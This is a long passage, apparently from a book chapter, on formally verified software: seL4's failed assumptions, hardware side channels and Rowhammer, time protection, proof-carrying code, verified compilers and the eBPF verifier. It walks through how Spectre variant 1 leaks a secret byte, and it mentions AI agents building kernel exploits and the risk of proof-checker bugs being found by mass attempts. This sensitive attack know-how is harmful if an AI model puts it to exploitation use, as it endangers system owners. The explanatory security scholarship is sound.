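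The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) disclosed that two assumptions had failed in verified configurations. The more serious flaw affected every earlier version for certain 32-bit Arm configurations. A program could map a frame, remove the page table that held the mapping, and then ask the kernel to perform a cache operation on the frame. The kernel did not check whether the frame was still accessible, so the operation crashed the system. The proof had not caught this because it assumed that cache operations could not affect the kernel. Klein and colleagues had warned that this assumption held only if the kernel used those operations correctly.

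The other flaw, in the assembly code that switches between threads, could let one thread overwrite a value in another's register. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of code outside the proofs, and Anthropic contributed several findings to that audit. The seL4 developers published their assumptions in one list, so auditors could start there, whereas Bernstein mentioned qmail's memory limit only in his reply to a bug report.

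### Attacks and everyday use

The best-known attempts to break into systems built with seL4 were part of HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. Engineers rebuilt much of the software on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional testers then attacked both. They found no way to take control of the quadcopter, even though they had its source code. On the helicopter, they started with full control of a Linux virtual machine that handled the camera. They could crash the virtual machine but not escape from it or disrupt the flight.

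The helicopter exercise was a demanding test of confinement because the testers did not have to break in first. But it gives no evidence about attackers who tamper with the hardware, jam navigation signals or send commands from a captured ground station. The testers' failure to disrupt a flight also does not show that secrets could not leak through timing.

The exercises also cannot isolate the effect of the kernel proofs. *Multicore seL4 Verification*, from Trustworthy Systems, reports that vehicles in the project ran a smaller operating system, eChronos, and a multicore version of seL4. The proofs did not cover the multicore version. In 2021 DARPA invited visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference to "steal" a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded. Like qmail's unclaimed prize, this is weak evidence of security unless we know how hard skilled people tried.

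Comparing verified and unverified code within seL4 is more informative. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009, while developers have found defects in the unverified configurations. One, disclosed in 2024, let a program crash a multicore version by making the kernel use an invalid pointer, a mistake the proof rules out in verified code. Another, disclosed in 2026, let a virtual machine and the program managing it run their own code in the kernel on x86 processors. The same project produced both kinds of code, so careful programming alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because features such as multicore support are harder to write correctly and may get less use.

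By 2026 seL4 was in national security systems, an aircraft communication system and electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, according to Heiser. He described it as "the assembly language of OSes" because it has no file system, networking or device drivers. Most successful deployments needed help from seL4's creators or from several graduates of their university. Systems such as LionsOS now supply many of the missing services, though they add code that may belong in the TCB.

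Klein and colleagues wrote from the start that their proof "does not mean that seL4 is secure for any purpose", and that anyone looking for an attack should examine the assumptions. The cache flaw let a program with the right capabilities crash a verified configuration of seL4. Admirers sometimes call seL4 unhackable for practical purposes, which overstates the result, though the contrast with Linux makes the claim tempting. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents built working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws in one scan.

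## Hardware flaws beneath verified software

The seL4 confidentiality proof assumes that a processor leaks nothing through effects outside the model, and all the proofs assume that memory changes only when something writes to it. Bernstein assumed that the processor running his sandbox does not leak secrets between processes, but called this assumption debatable. By 2018 researchers had shown that many ordinary chips violate one or both of seL4's assumptions.

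### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service that somebody else wrote. An operating system can keep the service away from the customer's other files, but it is harder to stop the service from passing the data to the service's owner. Lampson called this the confinement problem, and Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" in the same sense. Unlike wrong answers, a leak usually gives the customer no evidence of the fault.

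Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the service's owner can read. In others, the service misuses ordinary features. If the system refuses to open a file that another program is using, the service can open a file to send a 1 and leave it closed to send a 0, and the owner reads the bit by trying to open the same file. The service can also encode data in its bill, or slow the whole machine down in a pattern that another program can detect.

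Later researchers divided these routes into two kinds. A *storage channel* passes information through something that one program changes and another reads, such as the state of the file. A *timing channel* requires the receiver to measure how long something takes. Timing channels are harder to close because almost everything a program does affects the speed of the machine. Lampson pointed out that, with a suitable code, any nonzero effect can carry a message.

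Lampson proposed letting the customer decide how much time and other resources the service appears to use, and having the operating system enforce those amounts, if necessary by slowing the service down. He warned that this could add a lot of overhead. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that designers could close storage channels with little overhead but that closing timing channels would slow systems unreasonably. seL4's developers proved that their kernel has no storage channels and left timing channels for later work.

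### Spectre: a trace of work that never happened

A *side channel* leaks information through timing, caches or other effects that the specification leaves out. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Programs cannot read each other's cached data directly, but they can time their own reads to work out what is in the cache.

*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) combined this with *speculative execution*. A value may take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from main memory. If the next step depends on that value, the processor guesses the outcome and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results.

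Spectre variant 1 targets a program that receives a number x from an untrusted source. The program checks that x is within the bounds of a table, reads entry x, and uses the result to pick one of 256 slots in a second table.

1. The attacker sends several valid numbers, so the processor learns to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker sends a number so large that "entry x" is actually a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory. The attacker also makes sure that the table's size is not in the cache.
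3. While the processor waits for the size, it assumes that the check will pass. It reads the secret byte, say 75, and fetches slot 75.
4. The size arrives, the check fails, and the processor discards its work. But slot 75 stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read from each slot. Slot 75 is much faster than the rest, so the secret is 75.

The victim program has no bug, since it checks the bounds and never uses an invalid entry in a result. Kernels contain many checks like this one. The invariants in the seL4 proof do not help, because they describe only the instructions that the processor completes. *Penetrating Shields* (2023) notes that speculation can exercise "code paths that should be unreachable".

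Unoptimised attack code on an Intel laptop read about 10 kilobytes of memory a second. Kocher and colleagues found the flaw in three generations of Intel processors, in AMD's Ryzen, and in several Samsung and Qualcomm phone processors based on Arm designs. They also wrote JavaScript that read private memory from the Chrome process running it. Giving each website its own process, as Chrome now does on desktop computers, is therefore more important, because it leaves fewer secrets in the memory a hostile page could read.

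In a second variant, the attacker manipulates the processor's prediction of where a jump will lead, so that the victim briefly runs a code fragment the attacker has chosen.

### Meltdown: reading the kernel directly

Spectre makes a victim program read its own secrets. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018), published at the same time as Spectre, described an attack that let an ordinary program read the kernel's memory directly. Operating systems used to include the kernel in every program's address space, marked as off limits. This made system calls faster, according to course notes from MIT.

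When a program tries to read a forbidden address, the processor must raise an error. The affected chips could fetch the data and start on the next few instructions before raising it. As in Spectre, those instructions could use the secret byte to choose a slot in the attacker's own table. The processor then discarded the results, but the attacker could recover the byte from the cache. The attack did not require a bounds check or a mistaken guess about a branch.

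Lipp and colleagues read 123 kilobytes a second by handling each error as it occurred, and they reached 503 kilobytes a second on processors with a feature that suppresses the errors. Because kernels usually map most or all physical memory into their address space, the attacker could also read other programs' data. Copying eight gigabytes would take about four and a half hours at the faster rate and nine days at the rate of the Spectre demonstration. A password or key would take a fraction of a second at either rate.

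The attack worked on Intel processors dating back to at least 2010. It failed on the AMD and Arm chips the researchers tried, although those chips also began executing the instructions after a forbidden read. The researchers thought a faster version might work on them.

The danger was not obvious even to people who knew seL4 well. *x86 kernel address space side channels* (cmr, 2017), posted to the seL4 mailing list nine days before the announcement, discussed an early version of the Linux defence. It expressed doubt that seL4 was really affected, because it was hard to think of anything sensitive that an attacker could learn by probing the kernel's part of memory.

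### Rowhammer: changing memory without writing to it

Rowhammer, an attack that researchers described in 2014, alters data, whereas Spectre and Meltdown only reveal it. Memory chips store bits as electric charges arranged in rows. A program that accesses one row many thousands of times in quick succession can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip bits there, even without permission to write to them.

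In 2015 Google researchers used such bit flips to take over a Linux machine. They targeted page tables because one flipped bit can make an entry in the attacker's own page table point to memory that belongs to someone else. If that memory holds another page table, the attacker can rewrite it and gain access to all of the machine's physical memory.

seL4 keeps its page tables and capabilities in the same kind of memory. A program on seL4 supplies the memory for its own page tables, which might even help an attacker place one next to a row that the program can hammer. The seL4 Foundation notes that the correctness results do not apply if a cosmic ray randomly changes memory. Rowhammer is worse than a cosmic ray, because the attacker can repeat it until a useful bit flips.

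### Which theorems still apply

A theorem about seL4 has the form "if the machine behaves like the model, the kernel has this property". A hardware flaw can make the machine behave differently from the model. The theorem is still true, but it no longer gives full assurance about that machine, and how much assurance is lost depends on the flaw.

| Flaw | Assumption that fails | Guarantees lost |
|---|---|---|
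| Spectre | The model includes every information channel | Secrecy |
| Meltdown | The model includes every information channel | Secrecy |
| Rowhammer | The hardware works as modelled | Potentially all: functional correctness, integrity, availability and secrecy |

A Spectre or Meltdown attack can expose a user's secret key even though every register and memory location still holds the value that the model predicts. The kernel therefore still does what its specification allows, programs still cannot change anything without authority, and the confidentiality theorem remains correct about storage channels.

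Stolen secrets can lead to unauthorised changes, for instance when an attacker reads a password and logs in with it. seL4's capabilities are safer in this respect because only the kernel can write to the capability tables, so reading another program's table gives the attacker no new rights.

### Patches and new attacks

Operating system developers responded to Meltdown by removing almost all of the kernel from each program's address space. Researchers had designed this change, originally called KAISER, for a different attack. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) describes it as denying Meltdown its attack surface. The processor still reads forbidden addresses too early, but most kernel memory is no longer there to be read. x86 processors require a few kernel locations to remain, and the kernel has to switch page tables on every system call, which takes time. seL4's developers also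 added a defence for x86.

KAISER does not protect against Spectre. A programmer can add an instruction after a bounds check that makes the processor wait for the result, but this loses the speed that speculation provides. The defender's dilemma also returns, because someone has to find every check that an attacker could exploit.

Researchers then found leaks in other parts of the processor. *Fallout* (Minkin, Moghimi et al., 2019) showed that an ordinary program could recover, from a buffer earlier attacks had not used, data the kernel had recently written.

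In May 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich showed how to bypass a hardware defense in Intel processors. To block the second variant of Spectre, newer Intel processors record whether a user program or the kernel trained each jump prediction, so that programs cannot influence predictions of the kernel's jumps. But the processor makes this record slightly late, and if it enters the kernel first, it can attribute a user program's training to the kernel. Their attack, Branch Privilege Injection, read about 5.6 kilobytes of memory a second on an up-to-date Linux system, more than half the rate of the original Spectre demonstration. Intel issued a fix that slowed one generation of processors by up to 2.7%.

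That September, researchers at ETH Zurich and Google presented Phoenix, a new Rowhammer attack on DDR5, the current generation of memory. Despite the defences memory makers had built into DDR5, Phoenix flipped bits in all 15 SK Hynix modules tested and gained root access to an ordinary desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds.

### Time protection

Patches like these each address a known attack. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, proposed a general rule instead: what one domain, or group of programs, does must not affect how fast another runs. The researchers modified seL4 to enforce the rule with five mechanisms:

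- When the kernel switches domains, it clears the caches and predictors inside the processor core.
- It divides the larger caches between domains, using a technique called page colouring.
- Each domain gets its own copy of the kernel, and the kernel handles the little data that the copies still share in a fixed way.
- Clearing a cache takes longer if a program has changed more data, so the kernel always waits for the longest possible time.
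- Each domain receives only its own interrupts, apart from the timer that ends its turn.

Page colouring works because a page of memory can occupy only certain parts of a large cache. If a cache of size S is w-way associative (each piece of data can go in any of w places) and pages have size P, the cache has S/(wP) separate parts, or colours. The Intel processor in the experiments had a 256-kilobyte second-level cache with w = 8 and 4-kilobyte pages, which gives 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours. Its 32-kilobyte first-level data cache, also with w = 8, had only one colour, so the kernel could not divide it and had to clear it.

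Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in an earlier version of the same paper, measured how much a hostile sender could transmit. The first-level data cache on the Intel processor carried about 4 bits per transmission without protection and less than a thousandth of a bit with it. When only the programs' memory was divided, a sender could still transmit 395 bits a second through its choice of system calls, because different calls left different traces of the shared kernel in the cache. Separate kernels made that channel negligible.

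| Measurement | Intel Haswell | Arm Cortex-A9 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain switch, unprotected | 0.2–0.5 µs | 0.7–1.6 µs |
| Domain switch, time protection before padding | 30 µs | 27–31 µs |
| Domain switch, clearing every cache | 271 µs | 414 µs |
| Message between programs | Within 1% | 13–15% slower |
| Benchmarks with half the cache and an attacker on the same core | 0.1–5.5% slower | 2% faster to 0.3% slower |

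A domain switch takes many times longer than before, but it happens only about once every 10 milliseconds. The padded switch on the Intel processor lasted about 59 microseconds, or 0.6% of that interval. Some programs ran faster with protection because the attacker could no longer push their data out of the cache. These results make Lipner's pessimism about the slowdown look outdated, at least for domains that take turns on one core.

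On the Intel processor, the channel through the second-level cache shrank from 2.7 bits per transmission to 0.05 but did not close, probably because the kernel could not reset the *prefetcher*, which loads data before a program requests it. At that rate, a Trojan horse could in principle send a 256-bit key in about 5,000 transmissions. The design also does not stop domains running at the same time on different cores from signalling to each other through their use of the memory bus.

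Time protection blocks covert channels between a victim and an attacker in different domains, because the kernel removes the victim's trace before the attacker runs. Heiser's (2018) lecture slides presented it as eliminating the channels that Spectre and Meltdown need, but in Meltdown the same program leaves the trace and reads it, with no domain switch in between. JavaScript in Chrome could read its own process in the same way. Systems therefore still need the separate Meltdown fix, and websites that distrust each other still need to be in different domains.

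### A new contract with the hardware

An instruction set, such as x86 or Arm, specifies the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. Processor designers can therefore change caches and predictors freely, but nobody can prove from the instruction set alone that timing channels are absent. Verifying that a processor follows its instruction set would not have ruled out Spectre, because the instruction set does not cover the changes that speculative instructions leave in the cache after the processor discards their results.

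Heiser and his colleagues want a stricter contract, under which the operating system can either divide or reset all hardware state that affects timing. The x86 processor that Ge and colleagues tested had no usable instruction to clear only the first-level caches, so the kernel pushed out the old contents by reading through a block of memory as large as the cache. This method depends on undocumented details of how the cache replaces data.

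Engineers at ETH Zurich added an instruction, fence.t, to an open-source RISC-V processor. It resets all the hidden state in a core and waits for a fixed minimum time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that fence.t closed every known timing channel on that processor and increased its silicon area by only 0.4%. Resetting everything took no longer than clearing the first-level data cache.

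Buckley and colleagues also worked out how to reason about timing without a detailed model of the processor. Processors reorder memory accesses, so the exact sequence is unpredictable. The researchers calculate the set of every address the kernel might access while serving a domain, and prove that the whole set lies within that domain's share of memory. If the hardware satisfies the contract, the order of accesses within the set can't affect another domain's timing. This reduces the timing problem to a problem about memory, which the existing seL4 proofs handle.

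The proof is unfinished and covers only a single core. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) says that the proof relies entirely on the new contract. Sison's group can now run seL4 on a RISC-V system with the required features, including a large cache that the kernel can divide and clear in parts. Mainstream processors still lack some of these features, and Trustworthy Systems says on its *Time Protection* page that complete time protection is impossible on present hardware. The company PlanV plans to verify the implementation of fence.t, because a fault in this reset instruction would undermine everything above it. None of this protects against Rowhammer, a fault in the memory chips.

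### Does hardware make small kernels pointless?

Lipp and colleagues wrote that even error-free software "is not secure" if its designers ignore the hardware. A TCB includes hardware by definition, so seL4's roughly ten thousand lines are only the software part of it, and a modern processor is far more complicated than those lines. Because an attacker can bypass a verified kernel through the hardware, one could conclude that verifying it is wasted effort.

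An unverified kernel runs on the same hardware as a verified one and adds its own flaws. As a hypothetical example, suppose that over some period an attacker has a 20% chance of finding a usable hardware flaw and, independently, an 80% chance of finding a usable kernel flaw. The attacker then has an 84% chance of finding at least one. If verification cuts the chance of a kernel flaw to 5%, the combined chance falls to 24%. Perfect hardware would lower the attacker's chance from 84% to 80% with the unverified kernel, but from 24% to 5% with the verified one. Hardware matters more once the kernel is verified because it accounts for most of the remaining risk.

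The answer also depends on the security requirement. The helicopter in DARPA's programme had to keep flying under its operators' control, and Spectre and Meltdown would not by themselves have let an attacker change its course. A cloud company that runs rival customers' programs on one processor has to keep each customer's data secret from the others, and the pessimists are largely right about that requirement. Until better hardware is available, a customer with valuable secrets is safer on a separate machine than on a shared one running verified software.

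A small kernel also makes the hardware problem easier to address. On seL4, programs supply the memory for most of the kernel's records about them, so dividing the programs' memory between cache colours also divides those records. Ge and colleagues expected the same change to take significantly more work in other systems.

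## Proof-carrying code and compilers whose output can be checked

Proving the seL4 kernel correct took its developers about 20 person-years, and the recipient of a stranger's program cannot repeat that effort for every program. With *proof-carrying code*, the producer sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient verifies the proof with a small checker before running the program. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) developed the method for code that applications load into an operating system kernel, where one bad memory access can corrupt the whole machine.

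The receiver does not need to know who wrote the program or how they found the proof. A digital signature, by contrast, shows only where code came from, and a trusted author can sign an unsafe program.

### From policy to proof

The receiver begins by publishing a *safety policy*. It includes a precondition, which states what the receiver guarantees when it calls the program, such as which addresses the program may read. It also includes the axioms that a proof may use, and a *verification-condition generator*, a procedure that turns a program into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program never breaks the rules. The rest takes four steps:

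1. The producer compiles the program and runs the generator on the machine code to get the formula.
2. The producer proves the formula by any available method, then sends the machine code and the proof.
3. The receiver runs its own copy of the generator on the code that arrived.
4. The checker decides whether the proof is a valid proof of that formula. If it is, the receiver runs the code without any further safety checks.

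Step 3 deals with tampering. Altering the code in transit usually changes the formula, so the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe.

No procedure can find a proof for every safe program, so a producer may fail to certify harmless code. But checking a finished proof is mechanical. Necula and Lee wrote their proofs in a notation called LF, in which checking a proof amounts to checking the types in an expression. Their checker was about five pages of C.

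### A condition worked by hand

One of their examples is a kernel that keeps a table with an entry for each process. Each entry has two eight-byte words, a tag followed by data. A process may read both words of its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero. The kernel lets each process install code to access its entry, and calls that code with the tag's address in register r0.

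Let rd(a) mean that address a is safe to read, wr(a) that it is safe to write, and M[a] the contents of address a. The kernel's precondition is then:

rd(r0) and rd(r0 + 8) and (M[r0] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8))

The program below adds 1 to the data if the tag allows it. The generator works backwards from the end, adding an rd condition for each read and a wr condition for each write. When an instruction gives a register a new value, the generator substitutes that value into the conditions collected so far.

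| Line | Instruction | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Return | Nothing |
| 6 | Store r0 at address r1 | wr(r1) |
| 5 | If r2 = 0, go to line 7 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 4 | r0 := r0 + 1 | r2 ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1) |
| 3 | r2 := M[r1 − 8] | rd(r1 − 8) and (M[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 2 | r0 := M[r0 + 8] | rd(r0 + 8) and rd(r1 − 8) and (M[r1 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r1)) |
| 1 | r1 := r0 + 8 | rd(r0 + 8) and rd(r0 + 8 − 8) and (M[r0 + 8 − 8] ≠ 0 ⇒ wr(r0 + 8)) |

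The producer has to prove that the precondition implies the condition for line 1. Since r0 + 8 − 8 is r0, each part of that condition is already in the precondition. This simplification needs an axiom because the processor's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴. The axiom applies only if r0 holds a valid register value, which the full precondition also guarantees. The checker took 1.4 milliseconds to validate the proof.

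If the programmer had left out line 5, the condition for line 1 would include wr(r0 + 8) unconditionally. The precondition guarantees wr(r0 + 8) only when the tag is not zero, so the producer could not prove the formula and the kernel would reject the program.

Without help, the generator would go round a loop forever, so the producer must supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds every time the loop starts again. In the 1997 paper *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula certified a hand-written routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The loop's invariant is that one register holds a list and another holds an integer. The receiver does not have to trust the invariant, because the formula requires a proof that it is true at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it.

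### The packet-filter experiment

A packet filter is a small program that the kernel runs on every network packet to decide whether to pass it to an application. Necula and Lee wrote four in assembly language. Their policy let a filter read the packet and both read and write 16 bytes of scratch memory. The filter could only jump forward, so it always finished.

| Packets accepted | Instructions | Code and proof, bytes | Time to check, ms |
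|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as long as the code. The researchers' theorem prover took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof without the programmer's help, thousands of times longer than it took to check one. Sometimes the prover could not finish a proof until the programmer supplied a new fact about arithmetic.

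The researchers timed the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at Carnegie Mellon University. Their proof-carrying filters ran about ten times as fast as filters for the BSD Packet Filter (BPF), which interpreted each instruction and checked memory accesses while running. They were about 25% faster than filters protected by software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the machine code. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second. At that rate, the TCP filter made up the time spent checking its proof in about one second compared with BPF (1,200 packets) and about half a minute compared with fault isolation (28,000 packets).

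Much of the tenfold gain must come from running hand-tuned machine code instead of interpreting the filters. The fault-isolation filters were the same assembly code with checks added, so 25% is a better estimate of what the proofs saved. All four filters were tiny and had no loops. For a 39-instruction checksum routine with a loop, the researchers had to write the invariant by hand. They also warned that proofs can grow exponentially with the length of a program, although none of theirs had.

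### What the receiver still has to trust

The receiver trusts the policy, the generator, the checker and a model of the processor. Necula and Lee's model left out caches, timing and how the processor overlaps instructions, because these details did not seem to matter for packet filters. Spectre later showed that they can matter even for a program that checks every bound before it reads.

The generator was the largest piece of trusted software. *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001) put one implementation at 23,000 lines of C. If the generator has a bug, the receiver may check a valid proof of the wrong formula. Some systems also built in rules about data types, which their designers had proved sound only on paper.

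Appel proposed doing without the generator. In his version, the trusted definitions describe each processor instruction as a relation between the state of the machine before it and the state after it. The policy is part of the same definitions. If a program may read only addresses below 1,000, a load instruction has a next state only when its address is below 1,000, so a program that tries to read address 2,000 gets stuck. Writing s → s′ for one step and s →* s′ for any number of steps, a state s is safe if:

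for every s′, if s →* s′, then there is some s″ with s′ → s″

The producer has to prove, from ordinary logic and arithmetic, that the program never reaches a state from which it cannot continue. The producer must also prove any rules about types or loops that the proof uses.

Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built such a system for the SPARC processor with fewer than 2,700 trusted lines. An earlier proof-carrying system for Java had 36,000, and other Java virtual machines had between 50,000 and 200,000. Specification accounted for 1,865 of the trusted lines, including 1,465 that described the processor's instructions and 105 that defined safety. The program that reads and checks proofs therefore made up well under half of the trusted lines.

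The researchers cited an estimate that early web browsers with Java had one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 2,700 lines would have about a 41% chance of containing no security bugs, and 36,000 lines would have about a six in a million chance. The comparison is rough, since people may make mistakes at a different rate when describing a processor in logic than when writing a browser.

The smaller trusted part required much more proof. By 2001 Appel's group had about 30,000 lines of proof, and working out how to represent data that a program can overwrite had delayed them for over a year. According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, the project began in 1999 and had all its pieces in place by 2005.

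### Checking a compiler or checking its output

Few programmers want to write proofs about machine code, so in practice a compiler has to produce them. A *certifying compiler* emits evidence with each program it compiles. *The Design and Implementation of a Certifying Compiler* (Necula and Lee, 1998) describes one called Touchstone, for a type-safe subset of C. Many of the programs it compiled ran as fast as the output of ordinary optimising compilers, or within 15% of that speed. The user has to trust the condition generator and the proof checker, but not Touchstone or the theorem prover.

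Necula and Lee argued that checking a result is generally easier than proving that the method behind it always works. Developers can also change the compiler without redoing a proof about it. But Touchstone's evidence covers only type safety and memory safety. A faulty compiler that turned every addition of two integers into a subtraction could still produce a valid certificate.

*Translation validation* looks for that kind of error. After each compilation, a separate program called a validator compares the source code with the output and tries to show that they behave the same way. The tools that check seL4's compiled code do this. A validator will sometimes reject a correct translation, because no program can decide in every case whether two others are equivalent.

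A *verified compiler* comes with a proof that covers every program it compiles. The best-known example is CompCert, which translates a large subset of C. Its developers used the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, both to write most of the compiler and to prove it correct.

| Approach | What the proof or check covers | When it happens | What the user trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying compiler | A chosen property of one output | Every compilation | Condition generator and proof checker |
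| Translation validation | One output behaves like its source | Every compilation | Validator |
| Verified compiler | Every output behaves like its source | Once for each version of the compiler | Proof checker, language definitions and unverified parts |

These approaches can be combined. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy points out that an unverified compiler becomes as good as a verified one if a validator that has been proved correct checks each output and the compiler reports an error whenever the validator rejects it. This works because the definition of a verified compiler allows it to fail, so even a useless compiler that rejected every program would qualify. Leroy's group took this approach for some of CompCert's optimisations, since proving a validator correct can be easier than proving the optimisation correct.

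Under CompCert's theorem, if the source program never "goes wrong", the compiled program behaves as the source prescribes. A program goes wrong when it does something undefined in C, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a source program with a buffer overflow, and CompCert gives such a program no protection.

### Testing compilers with random programs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in output. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code at some point.

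Six of the wrong-code bugs in CompCert were in the unproved part that reads and simplifies C source. One made CompCert compile the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true, as false. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an instruction that did not exist. The assembler, which turns the compiler's output into binary code, caught the mistake.

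The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes after about six years of processor time, although they found bugs in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs.

Csmith was designed to stress optimisation passes, which makes this result more convincing. But CompCert did only fairly basic optimisation, so it had fewer chances to go wrong, and Csmith left out some features of C, including floating-point numbers, recursion and function pointers. Even so, this is one of the few experiments that compare proved and unproved code under the same attack, and the bugs it found in CompCert were in code the proof did not cover or came from errors in the proof's model of the processor. CompCert's main developer responded partly by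 extending the proof to some of the code where Csmith had found bugs.

*Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination*, a 2021 paper on two new optimisations for CompCert, lists what CompCert's users still have to trust. The list includes Coq's logic, the tool that translates the compiler from Coq into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, and the formal definition of C. It also includes an unproved pass that expands some instructions, and the assumption that CompCert passes data to libraries as other compilers do. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) adds the techniques that CompCert uses to call external algorithms. Engineers can avoid some of these risks. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose developers compile with CompCert and strictly avoid its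 unproved extensions.

### The eBPF verifier

Linux also runs other people's code inside its kernel, but it does not require the code to come with a proof. Programs written for eBPF, a much extended successor to BPF, filter network traffic and monitor the system. When someone loads one, a part of the kernel called the verifier checks whether it is safe. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that the verifier first checks the program's possible jumps and then explores its paths symbolically, without running it. Another part of the kernel then compiles the program into machine code.

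Suppose a program keeps only the lowest four bits of a number and uses the result to pick a byte from a 16-byte array. The verifier records that the result is between 0 and 15, so the access is safe. If it gets the range wrong, it may accept a program that reads or writes other kernel memory. In 2020 the security researcher Manfred Paul exploited such an error in the handling of 32-bit numbers to gain root access to Ubuntu Linux at the hacking contest Pwn2Own.

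The eBPF verifier's main source file grew from roughly 2,000 lines in 2014 to more than 20,000 ten years later, as developers extended it to handle new features and accept more safe programs. All of that code is in the TCB. With proof-carrying code, the equivalent complexity belongs in the producer's theorem prover, where size and bugs don't endanger the receiver. The eBPF approach is more convenient for programmers, who can use a standard compiler and don't have to deal with proofs. But many Linux distributions now let only privileged users load eBPF programs by default, so in practice the verifier is no longer the only barrier against a hostile author.

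Researchers have recently brought proofs back to eBPF. *Keel* (2026) describes two projects in which a solver outside the kernel proves facts that the verifier could not establish alone. In one, the verifier pauses to request a proof, while in the other the compiler prepares the proofs in advance. The solver is untrusted, so the kernel needs a proof checker. *Keel* formalises the checkers and reports 13 previously unknown bugs found in the process, some of which could let unsafe programs into the kernel. For some kinds of proof step, the checker read the premises but accepted any conclusion the producer supplied.

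### AI models as producers

Proof-carrying code does not rely on the producer's competence or good intentions, so it applies just as well to code from an AI model, provided the model can supply the proof. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs that provably met them. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On an easier task in Dafny, proving existing code correct, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Those figures are from September 2025, and the AI-written proofs about Signal and open-source libraries show what models could do in 2026.

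A success in these benchmarks means that the program meets its specification on every input, provided the checking tool can be trusted. Dafny had a higher success rate than Lean, 82% compared with 27%, but it has a larger trusted base. Lean checks every step of an explicit proof with a small trusted core. Dafny translates the problem into logic and passes it to a large automatic solver, whose answer it normally accepts without checking a proof. The solver fills in many steps that a Lean user has to write out, which probably explains much of the gap, though the tasks also differed between the languages.

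Even a low success rate can be useful, because a sound checker rejects every wrong proof and failed attempts waste only computing time. If a model proves a program correct in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts will produce at least one valid proof about 99% of the time.

Ordinary testing does not have this advantage. If a wrong program has a 1% chance of passing a set of tests, the chance that at least one of 100 wrong programs passes is about 63%. The same arithmetic applies to a proof checker with a bug. Developers have found such bugs even in Lean, and a producer that makes millions of attempts may find one by accident.

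### What can have a certificate

Approving a program takes little work when people can state the requirement as a short formula about the program and the machine, and when evidence that the program meets it is much easier to check than to find. Memory safety, termination, freedom from arithmetic overflow, and the requirement that a fast program give the same answers as a simple one all fit this description well. Necula and Lee thought a policy could also require a program to release every lock it takes, so that it cannot leave other programs waiting.

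Their packet filters show how much a certificate can leave out. The policy placed no condition on a filter's answer, so a filter that rejected every packet would have passed. This is easy to fix, because a specification can state which packets to accept. Writing a specification for a program that recognises spam is much harder, because the right answer depends on what the recipient considers spam, which no formula about the program can settle. The same problem arises in specifying good medical advice or a design that will please the customer.

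For programs like these, a developer may still be able to prove a narrower property. A proof could show, for instance, that a spam filter only moves messages to a separate folder and never deletes or forwards them. The filter might still move an important message there by mistake, but the recipient could find it.

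## Flaws in small proof checkers

A proof supplied with a program is only as trustworthy as the checker that accepts it. Designers keep proof checkers small so that people can get them right, but in the summer of 2026 AI models began finding errors in them. Between 22 July and 21 August, the developers of Lean, a proof assistant used by mathematicians and AI companies, released fixes for eight flaws that could have let someone "prove" a false statement.

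### One core for every proof

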